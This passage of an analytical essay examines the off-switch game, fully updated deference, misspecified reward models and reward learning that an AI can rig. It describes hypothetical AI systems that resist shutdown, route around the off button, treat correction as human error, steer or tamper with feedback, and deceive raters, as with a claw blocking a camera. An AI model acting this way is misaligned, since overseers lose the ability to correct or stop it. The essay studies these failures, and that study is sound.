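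The other reason, misleading signals, is harder to answer. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would like it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is perfectly reliable. But her answer may not reflect what she wants, because the line is bad, or she is lying, or she is deceiving herself. If the chance of this is more than about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking. This threshold is 0.5/41, calculated with the same rule that gave 6/13 in the earlier example.

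With a 2 per cent error rate, Rob would book even if it asked and Alice said no. It would put the chance that she wants the hotel at about 16 per cent. Since she would gain 45 on average if she wants it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, Rob would still expect booking to be worth about 2.8. Rob has no objection to hearing her answer, but the answer wouldn't change its decision. As Neth points out, an assistant can value information without having any incentive to defer.

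The limit of 1.2 per cent is so low because Alice has so little to lose. An assistant is more willing to defer when it recognises that the harm could be severe. Suppose it thinks an action has a 99 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −10. It will defer to a human who makes the wrong decision up to 1 per cent of the time. If the bad outcome is worth −900 instead, the action is still slightly good on average, so an assistant that couldn't ask would go ahead. One that can ask will now tolerate a human error rate of nearly 48 per cent.

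Whether the assistant asks first depends on whether it recognises that people might strongly object. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that sees even a small chance that people would hate an orange sky enough to reject the plan will ask first. One that expects them to find it a minor nuisance may go ahead. The off-switch game was attractive because designers who couldn't write down human preferences could rely on people to catch the resulting mistakes. But if people are fallible, whether the assistant lets them do so depends on its prior beliefs about their preferences, and Neth argues that those are presumably just as hard to write down correctly. This is the strongest point in the paper, and nothing in the off-switch game resolves the problem.

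Neth presents this as a dilemma for "provably beneficial" AI. Strong assumptions make strong proofs possible, but the agents they describe may never exist. With weaker assumptions, the proofs cover more agents but establish very little. A single failure to defer could be enough to cause something irreversible. This is a successful objection to a guarantee, but it doesn't show that failures would be common. Neth does think misleading signals are widespread enough that defenders of the approach should argue that failures would be rare.

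### What the theorem does establish

Before the off-switch game, the best-known formal work on the problem tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this produced at most an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The agent in Theorem 1 strictly prefers to leave the switch working and has no incentive to press it, even though it only maximises expected value and has no term in its objective for shutdown or obedience. So an agent can pursue an objective well without resisting shutdown.

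If the human is rational, the theorem holds however wrong the assistant's beliefs about her preferences are. An assistant that is 99.9 per cent sure that a disastrous action is good will still ask her about it first, and she will stop it. The assistant loses its strict incentive to defer only if it gives harm a probability of exactly zero. This gives designers the protection they wanted against their own mistakes, as long as the assistant believes that her choices are reliable.

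An assistant built to assume that people always choose correctly would defer to them whether or not they did, but it would also treat their mistakes as considered preferences. If the human approved a plan without noticing a harmful side effect, the assistant would conclude that she didn't mind the side effect and would rely on that conclusion in later plans. Neth adds that an AI that ruled out the possibility of misleading signals would be so bad at tasks that depend on understanding people that developers would be unlikely to use it for anything critical.

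## What happens when the AI has learned all it can, or learned from a wrong model?

An assistant defers to people because it is unsure what they want, and each answer they give reduces that uncertainty. In the +10/−20 example, it began 70 per cent sure that its action would do good, and deferring was better than acting at once if the human answered wrongly less than about 46 per cent of the time. Suppose it has since learned enough to be 99 per cent sure. Acting at once is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Waiting for a human with an error rate of p is worth 9.9(1 − p) − 0.2p, or 9.9 − 10.1p. Waiting is therefore better only if p is below 0.2/10.1, or about 2 per cent.

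Very little learning is enough to make the assistant stop deferring to a fallible person. Suppose the human is right 90 per cent of the time and her mistakes are independent of one another. A single "yes" takes the assistant from 70 per cent sure to about 95 per cent. It will then defer only to someone who errs less than 8.7 per cent of the time, and she errs 10 per cent of the time, so it has no reason to ask her again. If she said "no" anyway, her two answers would cancel out and the assistant would be 70 per cent sure again. Acting would still have an expected value of 1, so it would go ahead despite her objection.

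That decision is right given the assistant's evidence. The argument is about what happens when that evidence, or the assistant's interpretation of it, has led it to the wrong goal.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the general problem in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the reference website Arbital. He asked whether uncertainty about its goal could make an AI *corrigible*, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating its overseers. The hope was that the AI would let people shut it down for the sake of its own goal, because they know something about that goal that it doesn't.

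In Yudkowsky's example, the AI thinks three possible goals, U₁, U₂ and U₃, are equally likely to be correct, and no single outcome is close to the best for all three. It believes that people know which goal is correct and would do fairly well by it if left to themselves. It starts to pursue U₁, sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, and infers that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50 per cent each. It could carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, aim for the best compromise between U₂ and U₃, or shut down and leave matters to people.

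Shutting down can be the best of these five options even if people are much less capable than the AI. Suppose a perfect result would score 100 on the correct goal. The AI's best compromise scores 50 on both remaining goals, while people on their own would reach 60 on whichever is correct. The AI then expects 60 from shutting down and 50 from the compromise. It also expects about 50 from gambling on one goal, if the result would be worthless under the other. The advantage of shutting down depends on the goals being hard to combine. If the goals were to make paperclips and to make staples, filling half the universe with each would probably score better on average than anything people would do.

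Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers more evidence about which goal is correct, and pursues that goal. If the AI expects this to yield 95, it has an incentive to resist shutdown. The off-switch game doesn't include this option because the human's answer is the only evidence the assistant can get in that game.

Even an AI that is still uncertain about human preferences can have a reason to resist shutdown if it expects to be well informed later, because being shut down now would prevent it from using that knowledge. Early uncertainty therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI will defer to humans during that period, at least if it can plan that far ahead.

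Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, simplifies the argument to an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) People try to switch it off and point out that it isn't sure which colour they like. It asks them, learns that the answer is red, then kills them and makes red paperclips, because it no longer needs them once it has that information.

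Designers might try to block the sixth option by making the AI believe that it can't find out which goal is correct. Yudkowsky argues that this also removes its reasons for deferring. The AI deferred to people because it expected their actions to depend on which goal was correct, but in that case it can learn about the goal by watching them. If people would instead do much the same thing whichever goal was correct, with tolerable results, a more capable AI can probably find something that works even better in every case. And if its uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour, it has no reason to defer to humans. It will average over the possible goals and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

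Yudkowsky writes V for what people really want and T for the goal the AI would have after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably get. If T is close to V, nobody needs the off switch, but if T is far from V, the AI will resist shutdown just as it would if T had been its fixed objective from the start. It will also resist changes to its learning rule, because a different rule would lead it to a goal other than T. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning V is probably much simpler to write down than V itself, but in 2017 he knew of no formal proposal for such a rule that had survived criticism.

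### Does an AI that has learned the truth need correcting?

If an AI has correctly learned what people want, its refusal to shut down does not harm them and may help them. Rohin Shah doubts, for other reasons, that today's training methods would produce this kind of assistant, but he finds such a refusal acceptable. He argues that if a toddler angrily wishes its parents were dead, parents who cared only about the toddler would not kill themselves.

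Shah also expects such an AI to take its time. If it has a billion years ahead of it, a thousand years spent studying human preferences is only a millionth of the total, so the study is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of what follows. This is a good reason to expect the AI to be careful, but not to defer to humans, since it would want to stay switched on throughout.

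Shah acknowledges that his reply covers only an assistant whose assumptions are right. Parents do know better than a furious toddler, but people want an off switch in case the AI is the one that is mistaken. Its prior may assign zero probability to the truth, or it may be wrong about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. In either case it has a *misspecified model*, and more evidence may not help. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of an assistant convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she is biased against admitting to plain tastes.

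### An assistant with a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single sign error in a program can make an assistant ignore correction. The assistant chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human recommends an action, and the assistant treats her recommendations as evidence about θ, assuming a chance of under 1 per cent that she picks one at random.

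The assistant has the correct formula with 90 per cent probability. Otherwise, it has 2 + 52θ and doesn't know such an error is possible, so it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders.

Now suppose she gets a second chance and can order the assistant to shut down before the risky action takes effect. Shutting down has a value of 0. Her order can only change the assistant's estimate of θ, and under the faulty formula, continuing is better than 0 for both values of θ. The assistant therefore concludes that she made a mistake, and continues.

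| Case | Probability | Assistant decides whether to obey | Hard-wired shutdown, cautious orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula, θ = 0 | 45% | 2 | 1 |
| Correct formula, θ = 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Sign error, θ = 0 | 5% | 2 | 0 |
| Sign error, θ = 1 | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Expected value | | −1.05 | 0.9 |

In 5 per cent of cases, the assistant has the sign error and θ is 1, and these cases lower the expected value by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2. The third column shows the results of the best possible human orders, so no human strategy has a positive expected value.

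Carey's alternative is to hard-wire the assistant to shut down whenever the human orders it to. She can then follow a cautious strategy, in which she always orders the safe action and orders a shutdown if the assistant takes the risky one anyway. A working assistant earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an expected value of 0.9. (She can raise this to 1.45 by allowing the risky action when she knows that θ is 0.)

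The hard-wired rule makes the assistant obey a shutdown order, but it doesn't stop the assistant from avoiding places where it could receive one. Carey next adds a route to the risky reward that skips the state with the button, and the faulty assistant takes it. The assistant believes that a shutdown could lose it as much as 54 and that the detour loses it nothing, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accidental shutdown order is reason enough to take the detour. The loss of 50 returns, and again no human strategy has a positive expected value. Rewarding the assistant for accepting shutdown has its own problems.

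This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, under which the assistant has a strict incentive to wait only if it assigns some probability to its action being harmful. The faulty assistant assigns none, so it has nothing to learn from a refusal, and even a small chance of human error makes it prefer not to listen. Carey's conclusion doesn't depend on his invented numbers, which make the case look as bad as possible by setting a loss of 50 against a best possible gain of 2. An off switch is for use when other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the AI's prior and reward formula both being free of errors. Carey would rather have it depend on a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify.

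He also describes an error that the safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues would not detect. Under that safeguard, the assistant obeys its first few orders and checks whether its model agrees with them. Suppose its program treats a good action and a bad one as the same. Each time the human orders the good one, the assistant correctly predicts an order of that type, so its model looks perfect. When it begins to choose for itself, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the assistant will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

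### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from mistakes

Engineers can hope to find a sign error by checking the code, but a wrong model of how behaviour reflects preferences is harder to catch because it may fit everything people do.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which specifies what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. An observer sees only her behaviour. Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning. She may like coffee and be good at getting what she likes. She may hate coffee and always do the opposite of what would please her. Or she may want nothing and act purely out of habit. If each explanation is extended in the same way to everything else she does, all three predict the same behaviour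 in every situation, so watching her for longer won't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. The paper's main result is that simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite of what she wants. Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. For any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour, there is a second pair, made of the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward. The second pair predicts the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer because it needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

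The crude accounts of the coffee drinker are also about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be. A sensible account is probably much longer, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects her. For example, it would have to explain why anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts the price people are willing to pay, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. So a preference for simple explanations counts against the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point without proving it, and their results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible account is short.

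People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which they didn't get from observing behaviour. An assistant needs some of these too, and its designers have to supply them. The theorem doesn't rule out learning preferences with these assumptions, but if the designers supply the wrong ones, behaviour alone may never reveal the mistake.

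Economists face a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a person's choices as depending on what she wants, what she believes about the consequences, and how heavily she discounts the future. Her choices can't determine all three without further assumptions. Even an observer who knows her beliefs and her discount rate can't determine her rewards from her choices alone. If she faces ten situations with three options in each, her behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, but the observer needs 30 rewards. Sometimes researchers can instead assume the reward and, with reasonable restrictions, work out what the person believes. For example, a player who is serving presumably wants to win the game.

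The same ambiguity affects people's comparisons of AI outputs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person's choice between two outputs as the difference in the outputs' value, multiplied by how much attention the person pays, plus a default leaning towards one of them. Suppose people prefer output A to output B 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a total of 1 on the paper's scale. If they pay full attention, A could be better by 1 with no default leaning, or B could be better by 1 with a default leaning of 2 towards A. They could also be paying no attention to the content and have a default leaning of 1 towards A. A model trained to predict their choices would do equally well under all three explanations, even though A is better under the first, B is better under the second, and either could be better under the third.

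### How much damage a small error does

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so a lot depends on whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the preferences the assistant infers.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, compare reward functions by how they rank possible policies, because the numerical difference between rewards can be misleading. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 for the same outcome lead to the same behaviour if nothing else earns a reward, while rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 are almost equal but lead to opposite behaviour. If people are noisily rational in exactly the way the assistant assumes, the assistant will eventually learn a reward function that ranks every policy correctly. But Skalse and Abate find that even a very mild departure from the assistant's assumptions can cause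 very large errors.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model of the human can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Its results are more optimistic, though, because under certain assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In its experiments across several biases and environments, more accurate human models consistently led to more accurate rewards. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and that many of its results need a technical condition that may not hold in typical cases.

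The two papers are compatible. Better models of people seem to help, but a nearly correct model isn't guaranteed to be safe. The worst case matters more here than it usually does in machine learning, because once an assistant has stopped deferring, people can't correct the error even if they notice it.

Some errors are harmless. Milli and colleagues prove that an assistant which adopts whatever preferences best explain the human's orders can misjudge how error-prone she is without changing any of its actions, because the misjudgement makes all her preferences look stronger or weaker but leaves their order the same. The same error can change the actions of the theoretically optimal assistant, because it weighs her orders against its prior according to how reliable it thinks she is.

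Other errors can make an assistant disobey from the first order. An assistant that acts on its estimate of her preferences won't carry out an order if no value of θ that it considers possible would make that order the best one. For example, if it assumes that people want a room either as warm or as cold as possible, it will treat an order to keep the room at 20 degrees as a mistake, however often she repeats it.

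### What a broader prior can repair

Russell recommends starting with a weak prior, one that rules out very little, and letting the evidence narrow it down. This would work in Carey's example. Suppose the assistant gives the faulty formula a probability of 99 per cent and the correct one 1 per cent, and expects the human to order a shutdown by mistake one time in 200. A shutdown order is about 200 times more likely if the correct formula holds and θ is 1 than otherwise. One such order raises the probability of that case from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent. The expected value of continuing is now about −11, so the assistant shuts down.

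In simulations by Milli and colleagues, missing features did more damage than irrelevant ones, which supports the same advice. But the prior has to include the right alternative, and designers can't list every mistake they might have made. Carey points out that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. A real system would have to rely on approximations, any of which could leave something out or contain a bug.

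A broader prior over what people want also doesn't correct a false belief about how they behave. Broadening the prior over both brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In principle, an assistant could consider every explanation of a person that a computer program can express and give more weight to shorter programs. It would then give similar weight to her real preferences and to their exact opposite. If the weights were equal and these were the only candidates, it would value every action at zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about ratings. Without assumptions that separate value from attention and defaults, a Bayesian prior, a larger model or more data of the same kind cannot recover what people would prefer on reflection, because the competing explanations fit the data equally well.

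A different kind of evidence may help more than additional evidence of the same kind. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a system that only observes can't distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in another environment with rescaled rewards. The paper proposes that the system intervene to tell them apart. People can also say what they want. Shah notes that an assistant doesn't have to infer from someone's daily routine that she objects to slavery, because she can tell it. But the assistant can't believe everything people say, so it still needs a way to judge when they mean it.

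### Could an AI end up wrong and beyond correction?

Alexander published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except paperclips in one of a few colours. With a weak prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He saw no problem with an AI avoiding shutdown just to keep observing, as long as this is guaranteed to be harmless. If staying on might do harm, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI has a reason to ask about that too.

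Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating once further evidence is no longer worth the effort of collecting it, and then, while still uncertain, maximises the average of the goals it considers possible. He expects this average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule that people currently know how to state. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives him some support, because more observation may never settle whether a person acted from preference or by mistake. A weak prior keeps the truth among the possibilities, but it doesn't ensure that the AI will ever identify it.

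They also disagreed about an AI whose goal is almost right. Russell suggested that if the prior excluded the true goal but included one that gave people 99.9 per cent of the value, they would probably still be far better off than on their own. Alexander had written that the argument against deference applies even to an AI whose goal is only 0.1 per cent different from the true one. Both can be right, because an AI that achieves 99.9 per cent of what people want might resist shutdown without doing them much harm. But Russell's figure measures how good the outcome is, and a goal that differs from the true one in a single detail can still lead to a terrible outcome. Designers who get their model almost right therefore can't count on achieving 99.9 per cent of the value.

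Russell thought Alexander's account understated the progress made by having machines search for human values. He said that someone who writes down a correct method for finding square roots has done more than postpone the problem of finding them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress, but only towards an AI that never needs switching off. If the designers got one line of the learning rule wrong, the AI still wouldn't let them edit it.

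Alexander did not take a side. He thought the dispute came down to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. That seems right, and Carey's sign-error example proves that this can happen. How likely it is remains open, since neither Carey's example nor Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem indicates how often real designers would make such a mistake.

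Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that ordinary mistakes would be enough for a catastrophe. He compares an AI that makes such mistakes to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but isn't going to eat him. When people urgently ask an AI to shut down, their request is strong evidence that something terrible will happen if it continues. The assistant in the +10/−20 example is 99 per cent sure its action is beneficial. If it expects people to scream at it to stop in 90 per cent of harmful cases but only one in a thousand beneficial ones, then once they scream, it puts the chance of benefit at 10 per cent and the value of going ahead at about −17. Thorstad argues that an AI would have to be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, to carry on regardless.

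Thorstad is right that people who predict a catastrophe need to argue that the AI would be that confused. But he assumes the AI can still interpret a scream. Carey's faulty assistant can't, because its formula doesn't include any possibility that a scream could be evidence for.

If humans plead with the AI to shut down, it can also drop its plan but keep running to find out what was wrong with it, which is Yudkowsky's sixth option again. It would prefer to shut down only if it expected its own reasoning to go wrong even after taking the plea into account. Yudkowsky knows of no way to build in that belief. An AI that accepts evidence of a flaw in its thinking will normally correct for it and then trust itself again.

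Gleave questions whether people need, or even want, a strictly corrigible AI. He would rather have an assistant that asks when it is uncertain than one that asks before every minor action, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. A calibrated assistant that is 90 per cent sure is right about 90 per cent of the time. He also thinks that behaviour close to corrigible may be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. In the repeated off-switch game, for example, the assistant ignored the order to shut down but dropped the action that the human had rejected.

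That assistant had a correct model of the human, however. Carey's faulty assistant goes ahead with the action the human is trying to stop, and its confidence is badly calibrated. Gleave accepts that misspecified models are a problem for assistance games. He thinks that a practical system will have to pursue what people want and also stay cautious when its model is wrong, and that nobody yet has a good theory of how to do both.

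## Can the AI gain by steering the feedback it learns from?

So far, we have assumed that the assistant has no influence over what the human tells it. A real assistant chooses when to ask, whom to ask and how to word the question, and any of these can change the answer. Whether it gains from this depends on how its objective uses the answer. If its goal is whatever the feedback ends up favouring, it has an incentive to steer people towards a goal that is easy to achieve. If the answer is only evidence about a fixed θ, steering usually makes the answer less informative, which leaves the assistant worse off.

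An AI can learn to steer feedback without planning to. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes, describes a robot claw that researchers trained, using human judgments, to grasp an object. The judges saw the scene from a single angle, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Training rewarded this because it looked right to the judges. Language models that learn from users' ratings can learn similar behavior.

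The claw had a fixed objective of getting good ratings. An AI that learns its goal while it acts can change what that goal will be by steering the feedback it receives.

### A child who picks which parent to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues study an AI that learns its reward function while maximising it. In their running example, a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

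The child judges each policy π by

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h),

where h is a complete history of what the child did and observed, and R is a possible reward function. P(R | h) is the *learning process*, the rule that says how likely each reward function is to be the right one after each history. In other words, the child scores every possible future by the goal it would have in that future. Its choices affect h, so they may also affect which goal does the scoring.

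How much they affect it depends on what the child believes its parents would say.

| What the child believes | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on which career | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | May change the answer, but not in a direction the child can choose | Unriggable but influenceable |
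| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

A learning process is *riggable* if the AI's policy can change the expected reward function, meaning the average of the possible reward functions, each weighted by the chance that the AI ends up with it. The process is *unriggable* if this average stays the same whatever the AI does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the AI learns about its goal only by learning facts about its environment. Formally, each possible environment μ must come with its own probabilities for the reward functions, such that

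P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable learning process is also unriggable. The post *reward function learning the learning process* gives the example of a household robot. If the robot can set its own reward by pulling levers, it controls its goal. If its owner is instead waiting in a room to tell it whether to cook or wash, and has already decided which, the robot can learn its goal but not change it.

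When the parents answer independently, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. It is unriggable because the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks. But suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child would become certain that banking is correct if it asked the mother, and that medicine is correct if it asked the father. No fact about the environment can make both correct, so the process is influenceable.

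A riggable process can lead an AI to make a choice that is worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose again that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, but that asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it expects a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and becoming a banker, but only 1 from asking the father and becoming a doctor. Yet the penalty makes asking her worse than asking the father, whether the child is judged as a banker or as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

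They mention a case closer to ordinary software. An algorithm asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues turned the story into a simulation with a robot on a small grid. From the robot's starting square, money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. The robot earns 10 for reaching the money if banking is the goal, or 1 for reaching the stethoscope if medicine is the goal, and it loses 0.1 with every move. Until the robot has visited a parent, its learning process assigns equal probability to the two careers, even if the robot can predict what the parents would say.

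The researchers compared this robot with another whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They scored both robots by treating her answer as correct.

| What the robot believes about the answers | What the first robot does | Value by its own count | True value | Value for the comparison robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
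| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but unknown | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the robot knows that its mother will say "banker", it still walks to her and back before taking the money. This takes five moves instead of one, so it gets 9.5 and the comparison robot gets 9.9. The robot learns nothing by asking, but its goal doesn't become banking until it has heard the answer.

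When both parents will say doctor, the robot avoids asking them, because asking would commit it to a goal worth 1. If it stays officially undecided and pursues money, it values that plan at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. The plan's true value is −0.1, since medicine is the right career.

In both cases, the robot's learning rule is inconsistent with its predictions. The robot knows what the answer will be, so hearing it shouldn't change its beliefs, yet the rule makes its goal depend on hearing it. A robot that treated the answer as evidence about its goal would have updated its beliefs as soon as it could predict the answer.

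If the parents' answers are independent, the first robot asks the father because he is nearer. Half the time the parents agree, and the robot averages 5.2. Otherwise it pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. The loss arises because the researchers count the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's, the robot would have averaged 5.2. An AI can therefore score poorly when its learning rule treats two sources as interchangeable but its designers do not.

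### Changing the goal without changing the odds

An AI can gain by manipulating its goal even if it can't make any particular goal more likely. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip decides whether it plays white or black. Normally it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the 1 if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the learning process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then plays to lose.

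The post *uninfluenceable agents* describes how agents can exert this kind of influence by randomising their own preferences. An AI waiting for someone to choose between two equally likely goals could flip a coin instead. Each goal would still have the same odds, and the AI could start work sooner. The person would no longer make the decision, even though the AI hadn't favoured either goal.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, provided that the set of possible environments is rich enough. The AI's best behaviour is then also the same. For the parents who answer independently, the equivalent "facts" look like this:

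- if both would say banker, the true goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's;
- if both would say doctor, it is the reverse;
- if they disagree, it is half of each.

A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" thinks the parents are equally likely to agree or disagree. The expected reward is therefore 1 for becoming a banker (the average of 1.5 and 0.5) and 0 for becoming a doctor (the average of −0.5 and 0.5), so the child aims purely at banking, as before. This works mathematically, but no parent would describe their advice that way. An uninfluenceable learning process can therefore still be a bad one, because the facts that the AI is learning about may not be the ones its designers had in mind.

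According to *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a process that is unriggable but still influenceable generally becomes riggable if the agent can gain extra information. Suppose the child overhears its mother recommending banking to a neighbour. It now knows that asking her will give it a goal worth 10, while asking its father will give it one worth 5.5 on average. The process has become riggable, although nobody changed the learning rule.

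### Feedback as a target and feedback as evidence

An assistance game avoids these problems by putting θ beyond the assistant's reach. The most careful account of why this helps is by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They use causal influence diagrams, which draw an AI's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. (Arrows into a decision show what the AI knows when it makes it.)

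An AI can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Without such a path, making the AI more capable won't create the incentive. If every path from the thing to a reward passes through the AI's own later actions, the AI's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The method can't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing could affect another.

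Everitt and colleagues apply this to an AI on a grid that is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function has one setting for diamonds and one for rocks, each either +1 or −1. The function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the AI visits the user, the user corrects both settings. The AI can also change them itself by standing on certain squares. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the correct settings give a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, while setting both to +1 gives a reward of 2.

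| How the AI treats its reward function | What the best plan looks like |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive, whatever the settings are by then | Sets both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judges the future by today's settings, and plans for the effect of later changes on its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by today's settings, and plans as if they would never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |
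| Treats the user's correction as evidence about what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The AI that maximises the reward it will receive can influence its later rewards through the settings. The user cares about diamonds, not the settings, but the AI can gain from either. Everitt and colleagues call it *feedback tampering* when an AI alters or avoids the human feedback that trains or updates its reward function.

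The AI that treats the correction as evidence has no settings to tamper with, because its rewards depend directly on θ, which it can't affect. The user's feedback can affect those rewards only by changing the AI's later actions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under three assumptions, this AI's only incentive regarding the feedback is to make it more informative about θ. They give cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an example of this design.

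The +10/−20 action from the off-switch game illustrates the difference. The assistant is 70 per cent sure that the action will do good. If it asks the human a plain question, she answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. It could instead word the question so that she always says yes.

An assistant that treats her answer as evidence gains nothing from the leading question and has a clear reason to ask the plain one. She would say yes to the leading question in any case, so a yes leaves the assistant 70 per cent sure, and acting is still worth 1. Asking the plain question is worth 5.7, because a yes makes the assistant about 95 per cent sure, while after a no it is only 21 per cent sure and drops the plan.

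Now suppose the assistant's learning rule treats every yes as sincere, however the assistant obtained it. After a yes to the leading question, the assistant is 95 per cent sure and estimates that acting is worth about 8.6. It expects only 5.7 from an honest question, so it asks the leading one, although the true value of acting afterwards is still 1. The assistant can predict the yes but still treats it as new evidence, which is the same mismatch that led the robot to make its pointless walk to its mother.

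A consistent Bayesian can't have this mismatch. The average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equals its present belief. In the example, the probability of a yes is 66 per cent and of a no 34 per cent, and the average of the resulting beliefs is still 70 per cent. The assistant can choose how much it will learn, but it can't plan to shift its belief in a particular direction on average.

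### What the result assumes

The three assumptions behind the claim are that:

- feedback doesn't affect the world directly, but only through what the AI does after receiving it;
- what the human wants has no direct effect on how the world develops, so that feedback is informative only about θ;
- the reward doesn't depend on the feedback itself.

If what the human wants affects how the world develops, the AI may seek her feedback for reasons other than learning her preferences. For example, it might ask which route she prefers because her answer reveals where the traffic is. This seems mostly harmless.

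The other two assumptions are harder to accept because they don't hold in assistance games in general. In the formal definition, the human's action helps determine both the next state of the world and the reward. When the human made two paperclips in the paperclip game, she gave the assistant information and also added two paperclips to the world. The off switch is the most important case, since pressing it gives the assistant information about θ and also stops the assistant.

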